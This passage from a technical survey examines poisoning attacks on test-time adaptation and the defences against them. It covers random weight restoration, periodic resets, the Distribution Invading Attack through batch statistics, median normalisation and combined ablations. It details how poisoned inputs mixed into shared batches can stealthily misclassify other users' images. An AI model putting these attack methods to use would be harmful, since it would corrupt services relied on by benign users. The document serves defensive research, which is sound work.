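When the attacker has altered every image, no benign inputs remain to measure. The 100% column therefore shows how accurately the method classifies attacked images, which is a test of defence against evasion, and can't show whether it protects other users from poisoning. The source model never updates its weights, yet its accuracy on paintings falls from 78.82% to 12.40%. Tent's accuracy falls only about seven points lower, so most of the damage doesn't come from adaptation.

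The mixed streams give some indirect evidence. If attacked and benign images didn't affect each other, accuracy at a 50% attack rate should be close to the average of the results at 0% and 100%. The source model's accuracy is within half a point of that average on both paintings and photographs. The table shows the same comparison for Tent.

| Style | Tent, expected (%) | Tent, measured (%) | With SAFER, expected (%) | With SAFER, measured (%) |
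|---|---|---|---|---|
| Art paintings | 44.4 | 44.8 | 75.9 | 73.5 |
| Cartoons | 59.5 | 57.7 | 81.2 | 80.1 |
| Photographs | 68.4 | 60.5 | 92.7 | 91.7 |
| Sketches | 54.1 | 49.3 | 78.3 | 76.7 |

On paintings, Tent's results show no sign that the attacked images harmed the benign ones. On photographs, Tent falls almost eight points short, more than variation between runs would readily explain, while SAFER falls one point short. This is consistent with SAFER limiting harm to benign inputs, but the mixed scores don't separate benign images from attacked ones. The shortfall could also come from batch statistics, since attacked and benign images shared every batch.

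The earlier TTT experiment by Cong and colleagues did measure accuracy on separate images, and JPEG compression failed to stop the poison at any of three quality settings. The strongest compression gave the lowest accuracy, perhaps partly because they also compressed the evaluation images. Their attacker could also change pixels four times as much as the one in the PACS experiment, so the two results don't conflict.

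### Attacks that allow for the alterations

SAFER kept most of its accuracy when Koziak and Guo tested it against stronger attacks by an attacker who did not know about the defence. On fully attacked paintings, accuracy was 73.31% under the stronger AutoAttack and 73.10% in the matching run of the standard attack. When they doubled the pixel limit to 16/255, accuracy stayed above 65%.

The defence failed against an attacker who knew about the random alterations and designed images to mislead the model even after they were applied. Accuracy fell to between 13% and 18% under the weakest version of this attack and to about 6% or 7% under the strongest, not far above the 1% or 2% of Tent alone. The attacker also designed the images against the deployed predictor instead of a surrogate, so knowing about the alterations may not explain the whole fall.

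The result fits earlier findings on evasion defences that do extra optimisation on each input. In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) tested such defences with attacks tailored to each one. None was significantly better than a fixed model, and some weakened the model they were meant to protect.

SAFER, SAFER-A and equal weighting all failed to almost the same degree. Koziak and Guo concluded that relying on random alterations is the weakness, whichever rule combines the results.

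## Randomly restoring the original weights

Entropy filters, slow teachers and altered copies are all meant to stop a model learning from bad labels, but each lets some through. Stochastic restoration acts later, by returning a small random share of the weights to their original values. This undoes part of whatever the model has learned, so it works without identifying which inputs did the damage.

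CoTTA applies it to the student at every step, after the gradient update. For each weight it draws a 1 with probability $p$ and a 0 otherwise, and these draws form a mask $M$:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = M \odot \theta_0 + (1-M)\odot\theta$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. A weight that draws a 1 returns to its source value, and the others keep their current values. Wang, Fink and colleagues used $p = 0.01$, so in a network with ten million weights, each step restores about 100,000 of them.

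"Continual Test-Time Domain Adaptation" introduced random weight restoration to prevent forgetting. The paper argues that a run of hard images can leave a self-training model unable to recover even when easier images follow. Regular restoration stops the weights drifting too far from the source model. The paper also credits restoration with making it safe to train every weight in the network. Its experiments included no attacker, but a burst of poison resembles a run of very hard images, so restoration should remove some of the poison's effects.

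### How quickly damage fades

Suppose poison has shifted a weight and nothing else moves it. The chance that it has not been restored after $n$ steps is $(1-p)^n$. With $p = 0.01$, this falls to one half after 69 steps, or about 4,400 images at a batch size of 64. After 300 steps it is about 5%.

An attacker who continues to send poison can push the weight further at every step. If each push has size $d$, the average displacement $e$ follows

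$$e_{n+1} = (1-p)(e_n + d)$$

It stops growing when $e_{n+1} = e_n$, which gives

$$e^* = \frac{1-p}{p}\,d$$

For $p = 0.01$, the average displacement is $99d$. Without restoration, it would reach $1{,}000d$ after 1,000 steps and continue to rise. Displacement varies widely between weights, however. A weight that CoTTA has just restored has no displacement, while about 5% of the weights have gone at least 300 steps without restoration and have moved $300d$ or more.

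A smaller $p$ preserves more of what the model has learned but removes damage more slowly. With $p = 0.001$, the half-life is 693 steps and the displacement levels off at $999d$.

### When damage causes more damage

These figures assume that poison doesn't alter later updates. In a self-training model it does, because shifted weights produce worse pseudo-labels, which push the weights further. Suppose the existing displacement adds a fraction $g$ of itself at every step:

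$$e_{n+1} = (1-p)\big[(1+g)\,e_n + d\big]$$

The displacement now levels off only if $g$ is below $p/(1-p)$, which is about 1.01% for $p = 0.01$. At $g = 0.5\%$ it settles at $196d$, twice the earlier figure. At $g = 2\%$ it grows without limit, doubling about every 71 steps, and would continue to grow even if the attacker stopped. With $p = 0.001$, a $g$ of just over 0.1% is enough to cause unlimited growth. The size of $g$ depends on the model, the data and the learning rate, and an operator without labels cannot measure it directly.

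CoTTA keeps two copies of the model, which delays recovery further. It restores only the student, but users receive the teacher's answers. If sustained poison has displaced the teacher, a teacher with an averaging factor of 0.999 would need 693 steps to lose half of the displacement, even if the student were completely clean. In practice the student also learns from the teacher's labels, which pull it back towards the poisoned weights. The half-life of the teacher's displacement is about 1,400 steps if each batch moves the student 1% of the way to the teacher, and about 8,500 steps if each batch moves it 10% of the way. The 69-step figure applies to the student's weights, so the answers recover far more slowly than it suggests.

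### Restoring the teacher instead

Liu, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *CTTA-T*, applied the same random mask to the teacher. Their method adapts language models to tasks such as answering questions about a passage. The student gives the answers, and they restored the teacher's weights to avoid disturbing the student's. They also wanted to keep the teacher's labels from fitting one kind of text too closely.

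They ran two models through six streams of seven or eleven tasks. The scores are the percentage of answers that matched the reference exactly.

| Model | No adaptation | CTTA-T without restoration | CTTA-T with restoration |
|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-RoBERTa | 54.23 | 47.63 | 55.86 |
| XLM-RoBERTa, tuned for robustness | 58.45 | 55.72 | 59.41 |

Adaptation made both models worse without restoration, but with it both finished slightly ahead of the unadapted model. On one long stream, restoration raised the first model's score from 39.46% to 57.71%, compared with 55.94% for the unadapted model. Most of the benefit therefore came from preventing harm, and only a point or two came from useful learning that survived.

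Restoring weights in the teacher would directly reduce the poison's effect on the model that generates the pseudo-labels. But the student, whose predictions users receive, would stay damaged until training on the teacher's labels corrected it.

### Averaging with the source model

The average result of random restoration is easy to work out. Each weight takes its source value with probability $p$ and otherwise keeps its current one, so

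$$\mathbb{E}[\theta_{\text{new}}] = p\,\theta_0 + (1-p)\,\theta$$

This is a weighted average of the source model and the current one. ROID, the method in *Universal Test-time Adaptation through Weight Ensembling, Diversity Weighting, and Prior Correction* (2023), computes such an average without a random draw, by continually mixing a small share of the source weights into the adapted ones.

With the same $p$, the two rules remove poison at the same average rate but leave different networks. After 69 steps with no further updates, averaging has moved every weight halfway back to its source value, while random restoration has fully restored half of the weights and left the rest unchanged. A network's output depends nonlinearly on its weights, so the two networks can give different answers. The random mixture could well be worse, because it combines source weights with weights that had adapted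 alongside different neighbours.

On ImageNet-C with a vision transformer, ROID had an error of 45.0%, compared with 60.2% for the source model and 77.0% for CoTTA, whose error had a standard deviation of 13.3 points between runs. ROID also gives more weight to inputs that keep its predictions diverse and corrects for uneven class frequencies, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference is due to averaging.

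### Choosing which weights to restore

Brahma and Rai (2022), in *A Probabilistic Framework for Lifelong Test-Time Adaptation*, objected that CoTTA selects weights to restore without using the data. Their method, PETAL, estimates each weight's importance by approximating its Fisher information from squared gradients. EATA's penalty uses the same kind of estimate, but PETAL recalculates it for every batch. PETAL then restores the 3% of weights with the lowest estimated importance.

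It also adds a penalty for moving away from the source model. The penalty is strictest for weights that varied little near the end of the original training. The table separates the two changes by their error on a single pass:

| Method | CIFAR10-C, error (%) | CIFAR100-C, error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CoTTA | 16.29 | 32.48 |
| PETAL with random restoration | 16.16 | 31.62 |
| PETAL with Fisher restoration | 15.95 | 31.46 |

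Choosing weights by importance reduced the error by about 0.2 points on each test set. This gain is small, but larger than the variation between runs.

PETAL's rule for choosing which weights to restore may be worse than random choice at removing poison. A weight that a poisoned batch changes a lot has a large gradient, so PETAL is likely to treat it as important and not restore it. It might be restored during later benign batches, but only if its gradient on them is very small. Random restoration eventually reaches every weight, but PETAL may never restore one whose gradient always ranks above the lowest 3%, so the half-life calculation doesn't apply to PETAL. The penalty still pulls such a weight back towards its source value.

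PETAL also lost its advantage on longer streams, even without an attacker. When Sójka and colleagues ran it through 20 passes of ImageNet-C with batches of ten, its accuracy averaged 3.9%, compared with 18.0% for the source model. They had already cut its learning rate to a tenth of the published value, which often performed poorly.

*Parameter-Selective Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (Tian and Lyu, 2024) also uses Fisher information, but to decide which teacher weights to leave out of the moving average. Those weights keep their previous values and don't return to $\theta_0$. The rule can therefore keep new poison out of part of the teacher but can't remove what is already there. The method's stated aim is to protect the most important weights, but the formula in the paper leaves out those with the lowest Fisher information.

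### Resetting everything at once

RDumb, which Press and colleagues proposed along with the CCC test set, returns the whole model to $\theta_0$ every 1,000 steps. Between resets it uses ETA, which is EATA's filter and weighting without the penalty against forgetting. They found that ETA adapts to new noise very quickly, so the model recovers soon after each reset.

Under a steady push of $d$ per step, RDumb's displacement climbs to $1{,}000d$ and then drops to zero, averaging about $500d$. Random restoration with $p = 0.002$ gives the same average. The important difference is that RDumb's full reset removes all the damage together with the bad pseudo-labels it was causing, so no feedback loop of errors can last more than 1,000 steps. Random restoration never makes the whole model clean at once. However, poison that arrives just after an RDumb reset can affect users until the next reset, which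 may be 64,000 images later.

The full reset has done well on long streams without an attacker. In Sójka and colleagues' main experiment, RDumb averaged 53.3% accuracy over five streams with batches of 64, the highest of any method they tested, including those with frozen teachers. With batches of ten it averaged 46.2%, behind several others. They criticised it mainly for the sharp drop in accuracy after each reset. Hoang and colleagues found that their method, PeTTA, beat periodic resets at every frequency they tried, but they applied the resets to RoTTA instead of ETA. This may explain the disagreement, since resets suit a method that relearns quickly.

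Recent methods try to reset only when necessary. *RDumb++* (Mishra, 2026) resets the model when its entropy or the distribution of its predictions drifts too far. This added two to three points to RDumb's accuracy on the medium level of CCC, over nine runs of a million images each.

Lim and colleagues went further with Adaptive and Selective Reset (ASR), which decides both when to reset and how much of the network to include. It averages the raw class scores over a batch, converts them into probabilities $\hat p_c$, and computes how concentrated they are:

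$$C = \sum_c \hat p_c \ln \hat p_c$$

This is the entropy formula without its minus sign, so $C$ rises as the predictions concentrate in fewer classes. When $C$ exceeds its moving average, ASR resets the layers nearest the output, where corruption from wrong labels tends to begin. ASR resets more layers the further $C$ is above the average. It then pulls weights that were important earlier back towards an average of their past adapted values.

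The table shows accuracy in per cent on the three levels of CCC, without an attacker.

| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 33.9 | 16.9 | 1.3 |
| CoTTA | 17.5 | 9.8 | 1.5 |
| ETA | 43.2 | 19.0 | 0.3 |
| ETA with RDumb's resets | 49.5 | 39.4 | 9.8 |
| ETA with ASR | 51.2 | 41.9 | 17.1 |
| ROID | 49.9 | 40.5 | 12.5 |
| ROID with RDumb's resets | 49.7 | 40.1 | 15.4 |
| ROID with ASR | 51.4 | 42.8 | 22.2 |

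CoTTA falls well below the source model on two levels despite restoring weights at every step. ROID's averaging does much better, and periodic resets help it only on the hardest level. ASR's choices of when to reset and how much of the network to reset both contribute to its lead. In tests on ROID, the complete method averaged 38.3% over the three levels, compared with 35.9% when resets followed a fixed schedule and 35.4% when they covered the whole network.

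ASR's trigger depends on the inputs, though, so an attacker can partly influence it. Poison that causes confident errors across many classes might do harm without making the predictions look concentrated. An attacker could also send many images of one class to force unnecessary resets. That may do little harm, because Lim and colleagues found that extra false alarms improved accuracy in one test. A more serious concern is that ASR pulls the weights towards past adapted values, which could bring back poison that the reset had just removed.

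### An attacker who never stops

Restoration is most useful when an attack ends and the damage can fade. If the attack never ends, $p$ has to be large enough to limit the damage but small enough to let the model adapt, because restoration undoes both harmful and useful changes.

A simple model shows the conflict. Suppose the weights that suit the current conditions lie at a distance of 1 from $\theta_0$, and benign inputs close 1% of the remaining gap at each step. Poison pushes constantly in an unrelated direction and, without restoration, would leave the weights a distance $b$ from where they should be. Writing $k = 0.01$ for the benign learning rate, restoration multiplies both the useful and the harmful displacement by the same factor:

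$$f = \frac{(1-p)\,k}{p + (1-p)\,k}$$

The final distance from the ideal weights is then $\sqrt{(1-f)^2 + f^2b^2}$. The first term under the root comes from lost adaptation and the second from the remaining poison. A model that never adapts stays at a distance of 1.

| Strength of poison, $b$ | No restoration | $p = 0.001$ | $p = 0.01$ | $p = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.92 |
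| 1 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 1.82 | 1.11 | 0.93 |

Restoration with $p = 0.01$ does far more harm than the attack when the poison is weak. It helps when the poison is as strong as the useful signal, but if the poison is twice as strong, the model still ends up worse than one that never adapts. The best value of $p$ satisfies $p/(1-p) = kb^2$, so it depends on the strength of an attack that the operator can't see. Even with the best $p$, the distance at $b = 2$ is 0.89, so little of the benefit of adapting remains. The mathematical model leaves out feedback, which would make strong poison harder to contain.

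### Tuning p on long streams

Choosing the restoration probability $p$ is difficult even without poisoning. Sójka and colleagues ran CoTTA for 20 passes over four test sets, with batches of 64, and varied only $p$. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

| $p$ | CIFAR10-C | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-R | DomainNet-126 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 73.1 | 29.0 | 41.8 | 26.9 | 42.7 |
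| 0.01 | 53.7 | 24.8 | 35.6 | 13.7 | 32.0 |
| 0.001 | 56.0 | 52.8 | 50.5 | 45.6 | 51.2 |
| 0.0001 | 54.7 | 53.7 | 45.0 | 52.9 | 51.6 |
| 0.00001 | 54.3 | 53.6 | 49.0 | 55.0 | 53.0 |
| 0 (no restoration) | 52.7 | 53.5 | 48.9 | 54.5 | 52.4 |
| Source model | 56.5 | 18.0 | 36.2 | 54.7 | 41.4 |

The default value of $p$ was 0.001. Choosing $p$ on ImageNet-C using correct labels and applying it everywhere raised mean accuracy only from 51.2% to 51.6%. Choosing it separately for each test set raised the mean to 58.1%, but an operator would need labels from every new set of conditions to do that. Most of this gain came from CIFAR10-C, where $p = 0.1$ was 17 points better than the default. On DomainNet-126, the same value cut accuracy to less than half of the source model's.

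The last rows do more to weaken the case for restoration. Switching it off gave a higher mean than the default, and the best single value, 0.00001, is close to switching it off, since about 60% of the weights would never be restored during all 20 passes of CIFAR10-C.

The value used in the original CoTTA experiments, 0.01, had the lowest mean accuracy, and it did worse than both 0.1 and 0.001 on all four test sets. If restoration simply traded adaptation for stability, accuracy should change more smoothly with $p$. One possible explanation is that at 0.01 the student may contain a poorly matched mix of old and new weights, whereas at 0.1 it stays close to the source model and at 0.001 most of its weights have adapted together. The experiment doesn't test this, but a comparison with direct averaging at the same $p$ would help settle it.

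### Restoration needs a sound source model

Every method that returns weights to $\theta_0$ relies on $\theta_0$ being sound. Maharana and colleagues describe the source model as the fixed anchor in continual adaptation, and use "forgetting" to mean losing the general abilities that its developers checked before deployment. Restoration can't repair a flaw already in the source model. If someone poisoned the original training data to plant a hidden fault, restoring each weight also restores its part of that fault. Adaptation on benign inputs might have weakened the fault by chance, in which case restoration would strengthen it again.

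An ordinary weakness in the source model can also reduce accuracy after adaptation. Sójka and colleagues added increasing amounts of random noise to the source weights before adaptation, and in most cases the adapted models became less accurate as well.

A source model can be inaccurate under the current conditions and still be a good restarting point. On the hardest level of CCC, the source model classifies only 1.3% of images correctly, yet returning to it every 1,000 steps raised ETA's accuracy from 0.3% to 9.8%. The benefit here depends on how well the model adapts from $\theta_0$, which its accuracy before adaptation doesn't show. An operator also has to protect the stored copy of $\theta_0$ from tampering, because later restorations would copy any altered weights into the running model.

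## Corruption through batch statistics

Many adapting models normalise each batch with its own mean and variance, so a poisoned input changes the features of every benign input in the batch before any weight changes. Restoring weights can't undo this damage. Tent and several later methods recompute these statistics for each batch, according to the survey *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (2024).

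None of the three main defences prevents corruption through batch statistics. An entropy filter acts too late, and stochastic restoration can't undo a shift that the network computes afresh for every batch. A slow teacher is also vulnerable if it normalises with the current batch, as CoTTA's does, because poison in that batch can then distort its pseudo-labels and predictions.

### Ten values and one outlier

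Suppose a batch contributes ten values to one channel, the whole numbers from 1 to 10. (A real layer pools many more, because each image supplies a grid of them.) An attacker controls the last value and sends 60 instead of 10. The table shows the effect on three of the benign values. In the last column, the median replaces the mean as the centre, and the spread is the square root of the average squared distance from the median. The median here is the upper of the two middle values.

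| | No poison, mean | Poison, mean | Poison, median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | 5.5 | 10.5 | 6 |
| Spread | 2.87 | 16.68 | 17.28 |
| Benign value 1 becomes | −1.57 | −0.57 | −0.29 |
| Benign value 5 becomes | −0.17 | −0.33 | −0.06 |
| Benign value 9 becomes | 1.22 | −0.09 | 0.17 |

The outlier lifts the mean above all nine benign values, so they all become negative after normalisation. It also squeezes them together, because the spread grows almost sixfold. Centring on the median, which stays at 6, would keep the 9 positive, but the values would be squeezed just as much.

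If a share $r$ of the values lies a distance $L$ above the benign mean, the batch mean rises by $rL$, whatever the batch size. A bigger batch therefore dilutes the effect of a single poisoned image, but not the effect of an attacker who supplies a fixed share of the batch.

Pixel values have a limited range, so an attacker can't send extreme values directly. They develop inside the network. Wu and colleagues compared the statistics of all 53 normalisation layers in one network with and without poison. The difference was small until the last few layers, where it jumped.

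### The Distribution Invading Attack

Wu and colleagues were the first to demonstrate this route, at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2023. Their attacker knows the model's weights just before a batch arrives and can read the benign inputs in it, as a malicious insider might. The attacker doesn't need the training data or, in most experiments, any knowledge of the adaptation method. In the main tests, the poisoned images could have any valid pixel values.

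They used batches of 200 images at severity 3, the middle level. In each batch they picked one benign image as the victim and a wrong label for it. The table gives the targeted success rate in per cent.

| Test set and share of poison | Batch statistics alone | Tent | ETA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10-C, 5% | 25.87 | 23.20 | 24.53 |
| CIFAR10-C, 20% | 92.80 | 83.87 | 89.87 |
| CIFAR100-C, 10% | 93.73 | 72.80 | 86.67 |
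| ImageNet-C, 2.5% | 80.80 | 75.73 | 41.33 |
| ImageNet-C, 5% | 99.47 | 98.67 | 81.60 |
| ImageNet-C, 10% | 100.00 | 100.00 | 99.47 |

The method in the first column takes no gradient steps and is still the easiest to attack, which is the clearest evidence that the attack doesn't need to change any weights. ETA's entropy filter doesn't help on the CIFAR sets, where ETA is more vulnerable than Tent.

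ETA does better on ImageNet-C when the attacker has only five images (2.5% of the batch), but the filter may not be the reason. In these experiments each method updated its weights before predicting, so the attacker's calculations were slightly out of date. When Wu and colleagues made Tent learn five times faster, the attack's success rate with five poisoned images fell from 75.73% to 52.00%. ETA's updates may have had a similar effect. With 20 poisoned images, ETA no longer had an advantage.

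An attacker can also use the same attack to degrade predictions across the whole batch. With batch statistics alone, 10% poisoned data raised benign error on ImageNet-C from 47.79% to 79.03%, and 20% raised it on CIFAR10-C from 10.73% to 28.02%.

A targeted attack can be much harder to notice. In one version, the attacker also tried to keep the other benign predictions correct. With 20% poison on CIFAR10-C, accuracy on those images fell by only about two points, while the attack on the victim still succeeded more than 75% of the time. An operator watching overall accuracy would probably miss the attack. The attacker needs more poisoned images if the poison must also be hard to see. With pixel changes limited to 8/255, near-certain success on ImageNet-C took 32 poisoned images per batch instead of 16.

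### What the attacker has to see

Su and colleagues objected that an outsider would normally see neither the current weights nor other users' inputs. The attack did little harm in their stricter test, but that test kept poisoned and benign images in separate batches, so it doesn't show what happens when the two are mixed.

The attack is weaker but still works when the attacker can't see the model's current weights. *MedBN* (CVPR 2024) reports that when an attacker targeting Tent had only the source weights, the success rate of targeted attacks fell from 72.36% to 53.73%. That attacker could still see the rest of the batch. The 2026 attack by Nguyen and Nguyen needs neither the current weights nor the rest of the batch. It succeeds about 90% of the time, but only on victim inputs that carry a trigger, a pattern the attacker has chosen in advance.

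All these attacks require the attacker's inputs to share a batch with the victim's. An operator could prevent that by never mixing different customers' inputs, but the batches would be smaller and the statistics noisier. *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* measured accuracy with batch statistics alone at batch sizes of 32, 128 and 512, and found that accuracy rose with each increase in batch size in all 12 combinations of corruption and severity. A service with many small customers therefore has a good reason to pool their inputs.

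### Mixing in the source statistics

An attacker can't alter the statistics stored from training. Wu and colleagues therefore tried blending these source values, $\mu_s$ and $\sigma_s^2$, with those of the current batch, $\mu_t$ and $\sigma_t^2$:

$$\bar\mu = \tau\mu_s + (1-\tau)\mu_t, \qquad \bar\sigma^2 = \tau\sigma_s^2 + (1-\tau)\sigma_t^2$$

Earlier researchers used this kind of smoothing to steady the statistics of small batches. If the stored mean and spread in the ten-value example match the clean ones, then with $\tau = 0.6$ the outlier moves the mean to 7.5 instead of 10.5, and the spread to 10.8 instead of 16.7. The benign 9 becomes a small positive value, 0.14.

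Setting $\tau = 1$, which uses only source statistics, completely blocks attacks through the batch statistics but loses most of the benefit of adapting. When Wu and colleagues ran the adaptation methods this way, accuracy fell by roughly 15 to 50 points. On ImageNet-C, benign accuracy stayed high until $\tau$ passed 0.6, so they chose that value. They used only source statistics in the last layers because the distortion was concentrated there.

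With 10% poison on ImageNet-C, the two changes together cut targeted success by about 50 points with almost no loss of accuracy. With 20% poison, they cut it by only about 20 points. Starting from an adversarially trained model helped more, cutting targeted success by about 70 points with 20% poison. Wu and colleagues didn't consider the problem solved, and noted that an operator would find it hard to choose these settings without data from the new conditions.

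Another option is a running average of the statistics over successive batches. *MedBN* tested one that started from the source values and gave each new batch a weight of 20%. With 20% poison on CIFAR10-C, targeted attacks succeeded 18.18% of the time, compared with 83.91% for batch statistics alone and 33.91% for the combined defence by Wu and colleagues. However, the poison also affects later batches, and at this weight about half of its effect remains three batches later. DUA's running average has the same weakness, which is why a few early poisoned images did it so much harm.

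### Replacing the mean with the median

MedBN, short for median batch normalisation, changes how each layer calculates its centre. For the values $z_i$ in a channel, it uses

$$\eta = \operatorname{median}(z_i), \qquad \rho^2 = \operatorname{mean}\big((z_i-\eta)^2\big)$$

in place of the mean and variance. It needs no retraining, and any method that recomputes batch statistics can use it.

The theoretical case for using the median instead of the mean is a short theorem about a list of $n$ numbers, $m$ of which an attacker controls. The attacker can move the mean any distance by changing one number, but the median stays within the range of the benign numbers as long as $m$ is less than $n/2$, because moving it outside that range requires control of at least half the list.

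That range can still be wide. If a share $r$ of the values lies above all the benign ones, the median of the batch falls at the benign quantile

$$\frac{1}{2(1-r)}$$

At 20% poison this is the 62.5th percentile, which for a bell-shaped distribution is about a third of a standard deviation too high. At 40% it is the 83rd percentile, almost a full standard deviation too high.

The theorem also does not cover the spread. Because $\rho^2$ is still a mean, one extreme value can make it arbitrarily large, as in the ten-value example. *MedBN* reports that using a median for the spread as well gave a strong defence but greatly reduced accuracy. Using a median only for the centre works better in real networks than the example suggests. In the deeper layers, poison moved both the centre and the spread less than it did with ordinary batch normalisation. The steadier centres in earlier layers probably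 keep the distortion from building up.

The experiments added the median to seven methods and used images corrupted at severity 5. After the model had adapted to benign batches, the attacker poisoned one batch, supplying 20% of its images on CIFAR10-C and 10% on ImageNet-C. The figures are targeted success rates in per cent.

| Method | CIFAR10-C, mean | CIFAR10-C, median | ImageNet-C, mean | ImageNet-C, median |
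|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch statistics alone | 83.91 | 19.16 | 97.78 | 0.36 |
| Tent | 72.36 | 18.36 | 91.47 | 0.44 |
| ETA | 75.07 | 18.00 | 94.49 | 0.44 |
| SAR | 77.42 | 18.04 | 64.53 | 0.44 |
| SoTTA | 21.47 | 7.82 | 15.29 | 0.80 |
| Running average of statistics | 18.18 | 8.67 | 11.02 | 0.27 |
| Smoothing, with source statistics in the last layers | 33.91 | 8.76 | 32.18 | 1.07 |

The median helps every method, and on ImageNet-C it almost completely stops the targeted attack. On CIFAR10-C, a success rate of 19% is still high, because the model misclassifies about 15% of images anyway, and if those errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, the attacker's label would appear less than 2% of the time. SoTTA resists attack well even without the median. *MedBN* attributes this to SoTTA's running average of the statistics, not to its confidence threshold.

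None of the seven methods uses a slow teacher, so these measurements don't show whether CoTTA is vulnerable. The argument that it is vulnerable rests on how its teacher normalises. Koziak and Guo describe MedBN as related work but compare SAFER only with other methods.

MedBN is less effective against an attacker who wants to raise the error on all benign samples. This table gives the benign error in per cent when only the batch statistics are adapted. The shares of poison are the same as before, and 20% for CIFAR100-C.

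| Test set | No attack, mean | No attack, median | Attack, mean | Attack, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10-C | 14.92 | 15.19 | 31.02 | 22.34 |
| CIFAR100-C | 40.08 | 40.77 | 59.80 | 48.55 |
| ImageNet-C | 66.62 | 69.55 | 81.46 | 69.74 |

With the median, the attack still does about 40% of the damage it does with the mean on the two CIFAR datasets. On ImageNet-C it does almost none, but performance with the median is nearly three points worse even without an attack.

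The median protects less as the attacker's share of the batch grows, as the quantile formula would suggest. On CIFAR10-C, the success rate of targeted attacks against the median was 7% with 5% of the batch poisoned, 19% with 20% and 38% with 40%. Against the mean, the rates were 22%, 84% and 99%. Batch size mattered less. With the poisoned share held at about 20%, the success rate against the median stayed close to 20% for batches of 32 to 200 images and rose to 29% for batches of 16.

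The median also worked on a task with very small batches, in which a model labelled every pixel of street scenes. Each batch had three images, one of them poisoned. The attacker changed the label of a chosen pixel in a benign image 69.17% of the time when the model used the mean, and never when it used the median.

MedBN doesn't keep poison out of the weight update. When poison made up 20% of a batch, it still made up at least 15% of the inputs that passed ETA's and SoTTA's filters, because the model was confident about most of it. These inputs also had small gradients, so SAR's search for flat minima, which is meant to limit the effect of large gradients, did little to counter them.

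### Models that normalise each image separately

Some networks never compute statistics across a batch. Layer normalisation, the usual choice in vision transformers, takes the mean and variance over the features of a single input. Group normalisation does the same for groups of channels within one image. Neither calculation uses other people's inputs, so poison can't shift a benign image's features this way. A network that keeps its source statistics is also safe from this route, but it loses the correction that makes batch statistics useful. Wu and colleagues also exempt methods that predict each image independently, but say these usually perform worse than methods that use a batch.

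Changing the normalisation leaves the other two routes open, because a transformer that minimises entropy still takes gradient steps on poisoned inputs and can then produce wrong pseudo-labels for benign ones. Wu and colleagues note that in a model without batch normalisation, their attack would have to work through the weight update. That update can do serious harm by itself. Su and colleagues delivered their poison in separate batches, so the large losses they measured with Tent came mainly through the weight update.

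## What the defences achieve together

Each defence has weaknesses that another might cover. For example, an entropy filter lets confident mistakes through, but restoration could later undo some of the harm. Su and colleagues (ICLR 2025) tested several combinations on CIFAR10-C.

The experiment started from plain entropy minimisation, as in Tent, and added one defence at a time. The defences were, in order, an entropy filter with the strict threshold of $0.05 \ln K$, a consistency loss on altered copies, a slow teacher with an averaging factor of 0.999, and random weight restoration with $p = 0.01$. Half of the stream was poison, spaced evenly among the benign batches. The table gives benign error in per cent.

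| Defences | Low-entropy poison | High-entropy poison |
|---|---|---|
| Source model, no adaptation | 43.81 | 43.81 |
| Entropy minimisation, no defence | 54.07 | 73.86 |
| Filter | 46.24 | 35.86 |
| Filter and altered copies | 24.01 | 20.05 |
| Filter, altered copies and teacher | 20.22 | 19.76 |
| All four, including restoration | 20.41 | 20.30 |
| Restoration only | 29.68 | 50.68 |

In the original table, the last row has no tick for entropy minimisation, but this is probably a slip. The accompanying text describes all the defences as additions to entropy minimisation. Without it, the model would take no gradient steps, so the weights would stay at $\theta_0$, there would be nothing to restore, and the two attacks would give the same error.

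The filter is the stronger defence against high-entropy poison, where it alone removes 38 points of error and restoration alone removes 23. Restoration is stronger against low-entropy poison, where it removes 24 points and the filter only 8. These results fit how the defences work, since the filter lets confident mistakes through, whereas restoration reverses a share of every change to the weights, whatever input caused it.

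Neither the entropy filter nor random weight restoration is enough alone, because an attacker can choose which kind of poison to send. The filter's worst error is 46.24% and restoration's is 50.68%, both higher than the error of a model that never adapts. Combining them might do much better, since each works well against the kind of poison that the other handles badly, but Su and colleagues didn't test them together.

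With the entropy filter, the error under high-entropy poison was higher than expected. With ten classes, the threshold admits only predictions that give one class at least 97.5% of the probability, so poison that leaves the model unsure should have almost no effect. Yet the error was 35.86%, compared with 19.72% for Tent without an attack. Matching the poison's internal features to those of benign images may have made some of it confident enough to pass. Alternatively, the filter itself may do harm, as SoTTA's strict confidence threshold did when Gong and colleagues used it alone on benign images. A run with the same filter and no attack would separate the two explanations, but the ablation doesn't include one.

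A stricter threshold doesn't seem to have helped much, either. EATA's threshold is eight times looser, and under the same attacks EATA had an error of 45.20% with low-entropy poison and 29.73% with high-entropy poison. But EATA has other safeguards, so the comparison doesn't isolate the threshold's effect.

### Six combinations out of sixteen

The table covers six of the 16 possible on/off combinations of the four defences. Su and colleagues added the defences in a single order, which affects how much of the effect is attributed to each one.

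The order in which the defences were added makes the slow teacher's effect the hardest to judge. It was added third, when the error under high-entropy poison was already 20.05%, so there was little harm left to remove. It lowered that error by 0.3 points and the error under low-entropy poison by 3.8. Su and colleagues call the teacher a very effective defence, but they never tested it alone, and the table is consistent with either a strong defence added late or a weak one.

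Su and colleagues added the defences one after another. The altered copies produced the largest drop against low-entropy poison, 22 points, but were tested only with the filter already in place. The copies might do less without the filter, because uncertain poison would then reach the loss, or they might make the filter unnecessary.

The table also has only one figure for each combination and no measure of how much results vary between runs. This matters little for a drop of 22 points, but the increases in error of 0.2 and 0.5 points when restoration came last could be noise. It is safest to conclude that restoration made no clear difference.

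All the results come from one test set and a short stream, half of it poisoned. Sójka and colleagues found that moving teachers declined over repeated passes, so a short test could overstate how well the teacher works and miss a later benefit from restoration. The results may not carry over to other attacks either, since *On the Adversarial Vulnerability of Label-Free Test-Time Adaptation* describes existing defences as "almost ineffective" against its own.

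### How much learning is left

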